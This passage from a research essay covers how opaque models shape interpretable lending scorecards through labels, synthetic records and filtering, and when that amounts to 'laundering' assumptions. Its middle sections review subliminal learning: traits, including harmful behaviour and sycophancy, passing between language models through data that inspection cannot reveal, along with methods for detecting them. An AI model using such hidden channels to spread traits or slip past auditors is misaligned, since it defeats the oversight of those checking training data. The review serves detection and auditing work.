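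The last result is surprising, because extra information should not make an estimate worse if the researcher weights it properly. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), cites work by Ludwig and others in which combining model and human labels gave more precise estimates than human labels alone, especially when the model was reliable. The two findings may be compatible. Many of Baumann and colleagues' datasets contain only a few hundred or a few thousand texts, so 1,000 human labels cover much of the data and the model has little to add. For a lender with millions of notes, 1,000 labels would cover very little, so the model could add more. Camuffo and colleagues recommend having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, and combining several models and prompts so that the remaining errors are closer to random.

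The choice of texts for people to label matters too. Yue and Vance's program, Threadsafe, picks the comments that most affect the slope and are hardest to predict, then corrects for that selection. With 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, its margins of error were three quarters as wide as those of design-based supervised learning. In simulated audits, some of the 95% intervals from a version of prediction-powered inference contained the true value only 55% of the time, because small random samples missed rare comments that carried a lot of weight. A thousand well-chosen human labels were enough to reject Haiku's rising slope.

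A lender that has to hire people to label data anyway could also drop the language model and train a small model on their labels. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, did this with interviews of Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. Errors by ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 varied with the interviewee's characteristics, while small models trained on the sociologists' codes were more accurate and less biased. Those language models are three years old, and newer ones might do better. But as Ashwin and colleagues point out, checking a language model for bias requires human labels that could also train a replacement.

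*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) develops a correction for cases with no trusted human labels. It uses at least three imperfect labellers, which can differ in accuracy. No such method can detect an error that every labeller makes on the same texts. All seven language models in Yue and Vance's study flagged "you" too often, so adding more models like these may not remove a shared bias.

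### Generated rows are not new observations

If a lender sends its contractor synthetic records, a different error can arise: the contractor's table can look more precise than it is. Suppose the lender has 5,000 real customers and generates 50,000 fictitious ones. If 10% of the fictitious customers default, standard software calculates a standard error of 0.13 percentage points for that rate, as if the records came from 50,000 real customers. But all the generator's information about default came from 5,000 people, whose default rate has a standard error of 0.42 points.

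Two sources of chance add up here. The original sample of n customers may be unusual, and the m generated records vary around whatever the generator learned. If σ² is the variance of a single observation, the total variance is σ²/n + σ²/m. Software run on the synthetic file counts only σ²/m, so the contractor has to multiply its standard error by

√(1 + m/n)

For 50,000 records generated from 5,000 customers, the factor is √11, or about 3.3, and the corrected standard error is 0.45 points. Generating more records can bring the standard error down towards 0.42 points but never below. Even a generated file the same size as the original needs a factor of 1.4. Without that correction, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them about 17% of the time.

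This correction works for a generator made of ordinary statistical models with the right form. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) show in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* that it fails for deep generative models. They simulated a disease with five recorded variables and drew samples of 50 to 5,000 patients. They then trained several generators on each sample and had each generator produce a synthetic file the same size as the sample. They repeated this 200 times.

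In real data, the standard error of an average is proportional to 1/√n, so 100 times as many patients make it ten times smaller. Statistical generators followed this rule. With CTGAN, a widely used neural network for tables, the error in average age shrank by only about 13% at the default settings when the number of patients rose from 50 to 5,000. Training balances errors across the whole table and doesn't ensure that any particular average is accurate. Each trained network produces people who are slightly too old or too young on average, and more training data barely reduces the discrepancy.

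Standard software assumes that the error shrinks at the usual rate as the sample grows, so it underestimates the error more in larger samples. With CTGAN at its default settings, the reported standard error of average age was 66% too small for 50 patients and 96% too small for 5,000. A contractor with a large file would therefore be more likely to report a false finding than one with a small file.

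Decruyenaere and colleagues then repeatedly drew 5,000 records from a census dataset of 45,222 people to train a generator. When a 95% interval misses the true value, the corresponding test wrongly rejects that value, so the share of intervals that missed is the false-positive rate.

| Quantity | Source of records | False positives | With the √(1 + m/n) correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | Real | 4.5% | not needed |
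| | Synthpop | 16.5% | 5.0% |
| | CTGAN | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| Effect of age on income | Real | 2.0% | not needed |
| | Synthpop | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| | CTGAN | 40.6% | 22.8% |

Synthpop is a statistical program that generates each column of a dataset from the columns before it. The correction fixed the average age in Synthpop's data but not the effect of age on income. In this test Synthpop used flexible decision trees for some columns, so the conditions for the correction did not fully hold.

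A file can also look realistic but lack the relationships that a scorecard needs. In the disease simulation, Decruyenaere and colleagues tuned one version of CTGAN to match the real distribution of each variable. With 5,000 patients, its similarity score was 0.988 out of 1, compared with 0.933 for the default version. But in a regression on the tuned version's records, age and treatment had almost no effect on death, although both effects were real. The default version overstated the two effects by 22% and 24%. The similarity score compared one column at a time, so it could not detect that the relationships between columns had been lost. A contractor who used the tuned file to build a points table would have produced an easily readable table that gave almost no points for anything.

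### Repairing the synthetic file

A later paper, *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024), describes how a data holder can correct synthetic data before releasing it. To correct an average, the holder generates perhaps a million records, compares their average with the real average, and shifts every synthetic value by the difference. If real customers earn £30,000 on average and generated customers earn £31,200, the holder subtracts £1,200 from each generated income.

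For a regression coefficient, the holder estimates b, the amount by which the generator's coefficient falls short of the one the real data support. It then adds b(A − Â) to each generated outcome, where A is the predictor of interest and Â is its expected value given the other features. If the link between income and spending is too weak among the generated borrowers, this correction raises spending for those whose incomes are higher than their other features predict and lowers it for those whose incomes are lower. The contractor still has to apply the √(1 + m/n) factor.

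With the correction, the error in average age shrank at close to the normal rate in simulations, and the 95% intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time. For the effect of a treatment on blood pressure, the intervals reached that level with one deep generator, TVAE. With another, CTGAN, they improved but did not reach it. The researchers also drew samples of 500 patients from a large stroke trial and estimated the effect of aspirin on deaths. Seven of the first 15 intervals from uncorrected synthetic files missed the true value, and none did after the correction.

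The data holder needs to know in advance which averages and coefficients the contractor will want, and needs the real data to correct each of them. If the contractor wanted only one coefficient, a lender that knew this could calculate it from the real data and send the number. The method is more useful when the contractor also needs individual records, for example to test software or draw charts, and wants the main results to be reliable.

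In *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression*, Keret and Shojaie (2025) drop the requirement that the holder anticipate the analysis. Along with the synthetic file, the holder releases a small table of totals from the real data. To get each total, the holder multiplies two columns row by row and adds up the results, and the table covers every pair of columns. For yes-or-no columns, the totals are counts, such as the number of northern customers who defaulted. These totals are enough to calculate an ordinary linear regression exactly, so a contractor who wants only that doesn't need the synthetic records.

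A logistic regression, which many scorecards use, needs more than the totals. Keret and Shojaie rely on a property that the two regressions share. On the data used to fit them, each predicts exactly as many northern defaults as actually occurred, and the same holds for every other yes-or-no feature. The contractor can therefore calculate the linear regression's weights θ from the real totals, apply them to the synthetic customers, and choose logistic weights β that give the same totals:

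Σ (xᵢ·θ − μ(xᵢ·β)) xᵢ = 0

Here xᵢ holds the features of synthetic customer i, and μ converts a score to a probability. The equation does not use the generated outcomes, so the generator has to get only the features right and not their relationship to default, which is harder to learn. Keret and Shojaie prove that the error then shrinks at the normal rate if, as the original sample grows, the real data's logistic weights come close enough to satisfying the equation on the synthetic features. Releasing the totals is safe only when there are many more customers than columns, because otherwise the totals could reveal individual records.

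### Small groups in generated data

These corrections apply to one coefficient or average for the whole population, but a generator can also misrepresent a small group within it. Suppose 100 of the lender's 5,000 customers are self-employed people in the north, and only 4% of them default, compared with 10% of everyone else. A generator that has not learned how employment and district combine might give this group a default rate of 9%. In a file of 50,000 records, the contractor would see about 1,000 such people and calculate a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points either way. The table would then overstate the group's risk because of other customers' defaults, and the estimate would appear to rest on ten times as many people as the real data contained.

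A generator could just as easily exaggerate a group's risk, as CTGAN's default version exaggerated the effects of age and treatment. The simulations by Decruyenaere and colleagues do not compare errors between demographic groups, so they don't show how often generators narrow or widen such gaps. The lender can check by comparing each group's default rate in the real and generated files before it sends anything. Neither the contractor nor an applicant who reads the finished table can make that comparison.

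## Can inspecting the training data reveal the opaque model's influence?

Suppose the lender gives an auditor the points table and the complete file of training data. An opaque model wrote the labels or the records, but the file contains no note of this. The auditor wants to know whether a teacher model produced any of the data and what it passed on. Reading the file may not be enough, because one language model can pass a trait to another through data in which people cannot see it.

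### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect. Cloud and colleagues gave a copy of a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, through an instruction or extra training. The teacher then continued lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384", and a program discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the original model (trained it further) on the remaining lists. The resulting student, a language model rather than a readable table, also favoured owls.

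*Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that, with GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Both students had trained on numbers, so that alone cannot explain the difference.

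Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. A teacher that gave harmful answers passed this behaviour on through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with worked solutions to maths problems, even after the researchers kept only correct and harmless ones.

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and putting examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods worked reliably. The effect also occurs with ordinary text, not only numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teachers paraphrase sentences without changing their meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases chose the teacher's favourite animal up to 19 percentage points more often, even when the sentences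 expressed dislike of that animal.

### Why the starting point matters

Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are different models but passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved version of an earlier model.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that fits this pattern. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. For squared loss, a short calculation shows why. Let the student have the starting weights θ₀ and the teacher the weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On an input x, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. A training step of size η changes the student's weights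 by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, we take its product with Δ:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, and it leads towards the teacher whenever JΔ is not zero. The input x can be anything, such as a list of numbers or a program. If the two models start from unrelated weights, the approximation fails, so the argument no longer applies. The theorem covers only one tiny step and fine-tuning takes many, so the theorem makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

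Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A student learned the task without seeing any digits or training on the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

Traits transfer most consistently between models with the same starting point, but a shared starting point is not always necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites later work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

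### Can a hidden trait reach a points table?

A points table shares no weights with its teacher. Its starting point doesn't affect the result either, because a regression fitted by squared loss normally has a single best solution, which depends only on the labels and the features. A teacher's preference for owls could therefore change the table only by changing the labels in a way that correlates with a feature such as district or job tenure, and the change would then appear in that feature's points. The same reasoning applies to a decision tree.

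Subliminal learning should therefore not directly affect a points table or a decision tree. This is an inference, since the experiments so far seem to have used only neural networks as students.

The trait could still reach the points table indirectly. The lender might fine-tune a small language model to rate repayment plans, using examples written by a larger model with the same origin. If the larger model is biased against some group of applicants, the small one could acquire the bias from examples that never mention the group, and its ratings would then pass the bias on to the table. An auditor who inspected the lender's file would see the ratings but not the examples used to train the small model.

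Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that scores can transmit a trait too. Their student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, eight attempts at a time. A judge model scored each attempt, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal, and the student never saw any text from it. Kim and Choi compared each run with a second one whose judge preferred a different animal, to cancel out anything the two judges had in common.

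Of the 46 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair tested, 17 showed transfer. In two of these, removing only the difference between the two judges' scores eliminated the transfer. The effects were small. A typical one changed the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names by about 6%, and hardly any changed which animal the student named. When the judges instead favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's own answers shifted the same way in four of 12 combinations.

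Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination where the judge came from a different model family than the student, and none with a larger judge from the student's own family. Under the right conditions, though, even a label with one bit of information per example can carry a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), the judge stated only which of two answers was better, and its trait still reached the student. That paper leaves transfer between different kinds of model to future work.

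### Three explanations and what they predict

Researchers disagree about how the trait passes from teacher to student, and therefore about how widely the effect should occur. One explanation involves steering vectors. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that can push the model towards a trait when added to these activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that an instruction to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

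When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without any instruction, the preference transferred. The account also explains why some traits do not transfer. For four of 16 animals, the vector had no effect on the untrained model's preferences, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. If this account is right, the effect should extend to any trait that a single vector can produce, but it should rarely transfer between models, because they represent the same concept differently.

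Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, expect the effect to be much more fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A number called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

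The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. One student was trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it named the teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 97.9% of answers. When tested with the standard prompt for Qwen, the model it was based on, it did so in 0.9%. This suggests that a company could accidentally remove the effect by changing the system prompt.

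In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) attribute the effect to accidental connections in a model's weights that link "owl" to certain numbers. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. Noise should disrupt meaningful connections, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. If accidental connections carry the trait, almost any bias could leave a trace in the data, but only a closely related model could learn the bias from it. Two similar biases might also leave very different traces.

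These explanations overlap. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and accidental connections could allow numbers to carry a steering vector. The clearest conflict is over teachers that received their trait through an instruction. Hadley and Gultepe found that these teachers' students did not imitate a steering vector, but they computed their vector from requests to describe the animal, while Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the instruction itself. The two groups may therefore have looked for different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a vector on the numbers directly, which is harder to reconcile with the steering account.

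Neither the steering account nor the LoRA account seems to cover every case. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether number lists and similar data can transmit the ability to count letters. The student reached 59.8% accuracy, while the best steering vector raised the untrained model's accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%. Hu and colleagues trained only the part of two Llama models that converts words into numbers, instead of using the usual LoRA corrections, and produced transfer in both models, which had previously shown almost none. An auditor of the lender's rating model should therefore ask how the lender fine-tuned it, but not assume that avoiding LoRA makes it safe.

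### Recovering the trait from the data

The failed searches by Cloud and colleagues do not mean that the trait is impossible to find. Hu and colleagues found it by asking which instruction would make the data most predictable. If the teacher wrote its answers y to questions x under an instruction s\*, the average loss of the same model under another instruction s is

L(s) = H + E[KL(p(y | x, s\*) ‖ p(y | x, s))]

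H, the randomness in the teacher's answers, doesn't depend on s. KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. The teacher's own instruction therefore gives the lowest possible loss. For the number lists, the loss was 0.410 under the teacher's instruction and 0.516 under the model's default one.

Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the program SALVE first searches for a set of 128 artificial "words" (lists of numbers that no person could read) that minimises the loss. SALVE puts these where the instruction normally goes and asks the model to repeat its instructions. It then builds up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

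SALVE recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. An earlier method that, like SALVE, asks the model to put artificial words into text succeeded in 17, and seven other methods succeeded in none. SALVE also worked on data from which students had learned nothing, so a dataset can contain a recoverable trait without passing it to students.

In another test, the opaque model only selected existing data. A small model scored 740,000 pairs of answers by how much an instruction to flatter users increased its preference for the higher-rated answer, and Hu and colleagues kept 25,000 high-scoring pairs. Training on these made five models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the one that selected the data. For almost every model, at least one of three SALVE runs described the trait being transmitted. On randomly chosen pairs, the descriptions were nearly always generic,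 which suggests that false alarms are rare. But SALVE can also invent details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in one of its instructions about flattery.

A points table can also pick up a bias from how its training records are selected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 northern borrowers defaulted, the same rate as elsewhere, and an opaque filter discards the records of 300 of the 900 who repaid. The northern default rate in the file rises from 10% to 14.3% (100 of 700). Every remaining record is genuine, and an auditor would need the discarded ones to discover the problem.

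Other methods examine how training changes a model's weights. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher. They assume that the hidden trait changes the weights by a similar amount each time, while the changes from useful skills vary with the task. In the simplest case, their method divides the average change in each direction by its variance. If the change towards a hidden preference for owls averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, it scores 100. A useful skill whose change averages 5 with a variance of 4 scores only 1.25.

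Exaggerating the resulting direction made a model mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions, so the researchers did not have to know what to look for. Subtracting the direction removed the preference with little effect on the model's task performance. But the calculation produces a direction even when there is no trait, and a person has to judge what it means. The tests used one model and up to ten datasets per trait.

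*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates a student's weight changes into words and requires only one student. It identified the trait of nearly every student. But the trait's topic can be misleading about the teacher's attitude. Students of teachers instructed to hate cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, about as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The same did not happen with owls.

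A student may also learn a trait that differs from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 favourite colours and found that training often made a student more likely to choose the teacher's colour or a related one. An auditor who tests only for the teacher's known bias could miss what the student learned.

### Identifying the teacher

An auditor may want to know which model was the teacher rather than what it passed on. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) introduced this problem for language models. Directly comparing the teacher's and student's texts was unreliable, but grammatical patterns, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a verb, identified the teacher much more often than the 20% expected from guessing.

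*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a program called SCOUT. SCOUT gives the student and each candidate teacher the same questions and compares how often each sequence of three to five parts of speech appears in their answers. Some candidates write like every other model, so the program also measures how similar each candidate is to the others. It names a teacher only if one candidate is unusually similar to the student.

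To measure false alarms, Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list and counted how often each method still named a teacher. They used 19 student models trained on maths and 19 trained on conversation.

| Method | Maths: teacher found | Maths: false alarms | Conversation: teacher found | Conversation: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| DistillDetect | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
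| Earlier grammar method | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Language model as judge (Solar) | 15 | 4 | 15 | 5 |

DistillDetect also needs a copy of the student from before distillation, which an outside auditor rarely has. Each group had only 19 students, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15% even though there were no false alarms. SCOUT also recognised DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of 12 public models that other developers had trained further after distillation.

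The list of candidates has to include the teacher, and closely related candidates are hard to tell apart. Later training can also erase the evidence, so Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't prove there was none. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) gives further evidence that a teacher's style survives in different kinds of student. Its method attributed two students of GPT to GPT, even though one was based on Qwen and the other on Llama.

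### Labels in a lender's file

A points table produces no text, so these methods cannot identify its teacher. In the closest work on labels, *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish scores given by language models from scores given by people. When each item had several scores, such as a paper's soundness and novelty, a small neural network could do this almost perfectly from the scores alone (AUC above 0.99). With a single judgement per item, the AUC fell to 0.65 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, close to guessing. Li and colleagues therefore built a detector that also uses features of the judged text, such as its length, because language models tend to overrate long answers.

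The tests used chatbot answers, paper reviews and search results, not tables of loan applicants. A lender's file usually has one label per applicant, which was the difficult case in those tests, but an auditor could combine evidence from thousands of rows.

The auditor can at least check whether the labels are too predictable. In the earlier example of job tenure and district, luck leaves a squared error of 0.15 that no model can remove when predicting real defaults. If the labels are a teacher model's yes-or-no predictions, applicants with identical features all get the same label, so a flexible model could predict the labels of unseen rows almost perfectly. The check is weaker if the teacher used information missing from the file.

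Inspection fails completely if the lender draws each label at random from the teacher's probabilities. In the third case described earlier, the teacher gave northern applicants with short tenure a risk of 0.40, although their true risk was 0.30. The lender would mark 40% of them as defaulters, and its file would look exactly as it would if 40% of them really defaulted. No statistical test on the file can tell the two apart, however many rows the file contains. The auditor would need a reliable record of where the labels came from, or real outcomes for comparable applicants.

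## When is it fair to call this laundering?

Someone who sees only the finished points table has even less to go on than an auditor with the training file, and will probably assume that the table summarises how past borrowers repaid. A lender has laundered one of its teacher's assumptions if three conditions hold:

1. The assumption has no independent support. Neither recorded outcomes nor any other evidence backs it, apart from the teacher's own predictions.
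2. The student's rule contains the assumption.
3. The lender's way of presenting the rule leads readers to credit the assumption to outcomes, or to the judgement of people who can answer for it.

The charge concerns the provenance of the data, since anyone can read the rule itself. The clearest cases involve labels.

A laundered assumption can be true. Suppose the teacher predicts more defaults in the northern district, the lender has no northern repayment records, and northerners later do default more often. The table was right to penalize the district, but until those loans came due, its readers were trusting evidence that did not exist. Once repayment records confirm the penalty, the first condition no longer holds, and it is no longer fair to call the assumption laundered.

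Support is also a matter of degree, because teachers are usually trained on real outcomes. FICO's ensemble for home equity loans was trained on loan outcomes, so any pattern it found in the defaults has some support in the data, although only 0.2% of the loans had gone bad. How much support is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim inductive risk, and Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that it raises the standard for validating a model against the world. By that reasoning, a lender that uses its table to decide who gets a brochure needs less evidence for a northern penalty than one that uses it to refuse mortgages.

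### Error, imitation and deception

| Case | Condition that fails | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| A table fitted to 90 repayments penalises the north by chance | There is no teacher | Plain error |
| A copy of a hospital's neural network gives asthma patients a lower risk of dying from pneumonia | The first, since recorded deaths support the pattern | True of the data, dangerous for choosing treatment |
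| The teacher's errors cancel within every line of the table | The second | Harmless imitation |
| The lender announces that the points imitate a model and that nobody has tested them | The third | Disclosed imitation |
| The lender announces that untested points from a teacher reflect its lending experience | None | Laundering |

In the last case the lender may believe what it says. Money laundering is deliberate, but the three conditions do not include intent. An analyst might distil an opaque model into the table and then leave the company, and a colleague might later describe the table in good faith as a summary of past lending. If the lender knows the penalty is false and uses the table to hide where the penalty came from, it is also deceiving people.

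Fairwashing, a related term, means giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Datta and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a model to hide its discrimination from LIME and SHAP. This kind of fairwashing misrepresents what a model does, whereas a laundered points table shows exactly what it does, including the northern penalty, and misleads readers only about the reason for the penalty.

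Philosophers also write about agency laundering, which Rubel, Castro and Pham define in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* as having a technology take some action and letting it keep others from demanding an account of the bad results. Johnston (2023) argues in *The Algorithm Decides* that this often happens innocently, when someone simplifies an opaque system to help people understand it. A lender with a laundered scorecard does nearly the reverse of hiding a human decision behind a machine, because it presents a machine's prediction as experience or human judgement.

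The conditions also apply to the other ways an opaque model can shape the training data. When a language model rates repayment plans for realism, the interpretable model's weight on that rating is fitted to recorded repayments, so readers have reason to trust the weight. But the column's name misleads them if the ratings partly reward fluent writing. When the opaque model generates synthetic records, readers may mistake invented borrowers for real ones. When it filters records, every record left may be genuine, but the default rate in the file also depends on which records were discarded.

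### The argument and its premises

The general case for the charge has three premises:

1. Readers assume that a transparent rule comes from outcomes or from accountable people.
2. If a teacher has shaped the training data, parts of the rule come from the teacher.
3. The rule does not show which parts those are.

If all three are true, the transparency of the rule lends the teacher's assumptions credit that they have not earned.

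The second premise follows from the algebra of copying, except where the teacher's errors average out. The third premise follows because a teacher that is right about the northern district can produce the same table as one that is wrong about it.

The first premise is less secure, because it is a claim about readers and the evidence for it is indirect. Rudin presents a three-rule list that predicts rearrest from age, sex and earlier offences. It looks like a rule of thumb somebody made up without data, but an algorithm found it. People have designed scoring systems by hand since at least 1928, and physicians have developed hundreds. Someone who sees a points table therefore has good reason to think it came from experts or past records, and little reason to think a second model was involved. A survey of applicants or regulators could test whether they think this way.

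In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas describe a gap much like the one in the third premise. They distinguish models that people cannot understand from models whose rules people can follow but cannot make sense of. If a pneumonia model relied on skin cancer, for instance, a doctor could read the rule easily and still not know whether to believe it, because describing a rule does not explain why it is the rule.

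Selbst and Barocas say one has to ask how a model's developers worked. A lender may want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook, and each aim leads to a different model. The developers also decide what to predict, which data to collect and how to label the examples. A reader usually cannot recover these decisions from the finished model, so Selbst and Barocas want developers to document them. They do not discuss labels that come from another model, but their reasoning extends naturally to them.

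### Two identical scorecards

None of these authors considers a distilled scorecard, but a thought experiment can show what the argument implies for one. Lenders A and B work in different countries, each with a northern district. Both lenders publish the same table, which starts from a 10% risk of default and adds 20 percentage points for short job tenure and 10 for living in the north. Both refuse anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. In each country, half the applicants have short tenure, and half of each tenure group live in the north.

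Lender A fitted its table to 1,000 repayment records. Lender B has no repayment records yet, so it fitted its table to a teacher's predictions for 1,000 applicants. Northerners are riskier by 10 percentage points in A's country but not in B's, where the teacher wrongly predicts that they are.

Anyone can use either table to work out an applicant's score. A reader can also learn from A's table and the records behind it that northerners default more often, by 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 5, while B's table shows only what a model predicted. Standard regression software would report a margin of error of zero for B's penalty, because the teacher's predictions fit the table perfectly, so the unsupported penalty would look more precise than the supported one.

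Readers can use the tables to predict both lenders' decisions perfectly, but only A's table accurately predicts defaults. If each lender approved 1,000 typical northerners, readers of either table would expect 300 defaults. A would see about 300 and B about 200. Both lenders refuse all northerners, so neither would notice at once if northern default rates fell. But if A then lent to a sample of northerners and refitted its table to enough of their repayments, the penalty would shrink. Refitting B's table to the same teacher would leave its penalty unchanged.

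A northerner with long tenure has a predicted risk of 20%, so both lenders refuse the loan. The objection that a lender should never consider where people live applies equally to both tables. Someone who thinks the penalty is factually wrong needs different evidence in each country. A's applicant can ask for the repayment records and check whether they are out of date, or whether northerners defaulted because the lender charged them more.

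B's applicant would need to ask what the teacher learned from and how well it predicts for northerners. If B has said its table came from lending experience, the applicant will probably ask for repayment records instead, and may give up if B won't release them. B's applicant has the stronger complaint, because their true risk is only 10% and B should have approved the loan. A quarter of B's applicants are in this position.

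B's table lacks the link between model and world that Sullivan describes in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation was completely readable but had this problem. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were its own kind. The board ended up segregated, which showed how mild preferences could divide a city, but not that they had divided any real one. Evidence that they had done so came only many years later, and it was limited.

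Sullivan then compares three equally opaque neural networks, with link uncertainty rising from the first to the third. The first identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. The second predicts diseases from medical records, but seems partly to track doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given one gay and one straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. But it relied partly on grooming and on how people pose, so it is poor evidence for the biological theory that its makers wanted to support.

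Sullivan's argument is about science, so applying it to lending extends it. A distilled table needs two links, one from the student to the teacher and one from the teacher to the borrowers. High fidelity is evidence only for the first. The same reasoning can also favour a lender. If B had tested its teacher on northern borrowers and found it accurate, the table would have had a good link to the world despite the opaque model in between, and the first condition for laundering would not have been met.

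Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, discusses Sullivan's comparison with toy models like Schelling's and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without deriving them from a theory. In those terms, A's table describes how borrowers repay and B's how the teacher predicts.

### Does the origin of a rule matter?

One could object that a rule's origin has no bearing on whether it is justified. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses this distinction to defend opaque models in science. In one case, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and a number called the signature, and trained a neural network to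 predict one from the other. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The mathematicians worked out which inputs mattered most, formed a conjecture, corrected it when they found counterexamples, and proved the result. The proof justifies the result regardless of where the idea came from.

Duede's second case is closer to distillation. A network forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Geophysicists then found three known physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's forecasts. According to Duede, the improved theory does not depend on the network for its justification, because it agrees with basic physics and predicts aftershocks better than the old theory did.

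Duede's condition is that scientists justify the result "by means distinct from those used to produce it". Duede does not discuss scorecards, but lender B fails this condition. It built the table to agree with the teacher, and that agreement is its only evidence for the table. The distinction therefore supports the charge of laundering against B, since B presents a conjecture as if it had already passed a test.

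Some developers do keep discovery and justification apart. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, use an opaque ensemble to speed up the search for a small, accurate decision tree. The search considers only cut-points that the ensemble found useful. It also stops improving a branch once the branch does as well as the ensemble on the same cases. But the program scores every candidate tree by

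share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

and it counts the mistakes against the true labels. (λ is the penalty for each extra leaf.) The ensemble can cause the program to miss a better tree, but it cannot make a wrong prediction count as a right one. A developer would still need fresh data to rule out patterns that arose by chance.

Lender B could supply the missing justification later, but it would have to test the northern penalty itself, because a test of the whole table can leave a single line without support. If B lent to everyone for a trial period, recorded 1,000 outcomes and reported only the AUC, its table would score about 0.66 with or without the penalty, which only reorders people within a tenure group at random. A's table, where the penalty is correct, would score about 0.67, so a regulator could not use these figures to tell the two lenders apart. If B instead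 compared its northern predictions with what happened, it would find an average prediction of 30% and a default rate of about 20%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

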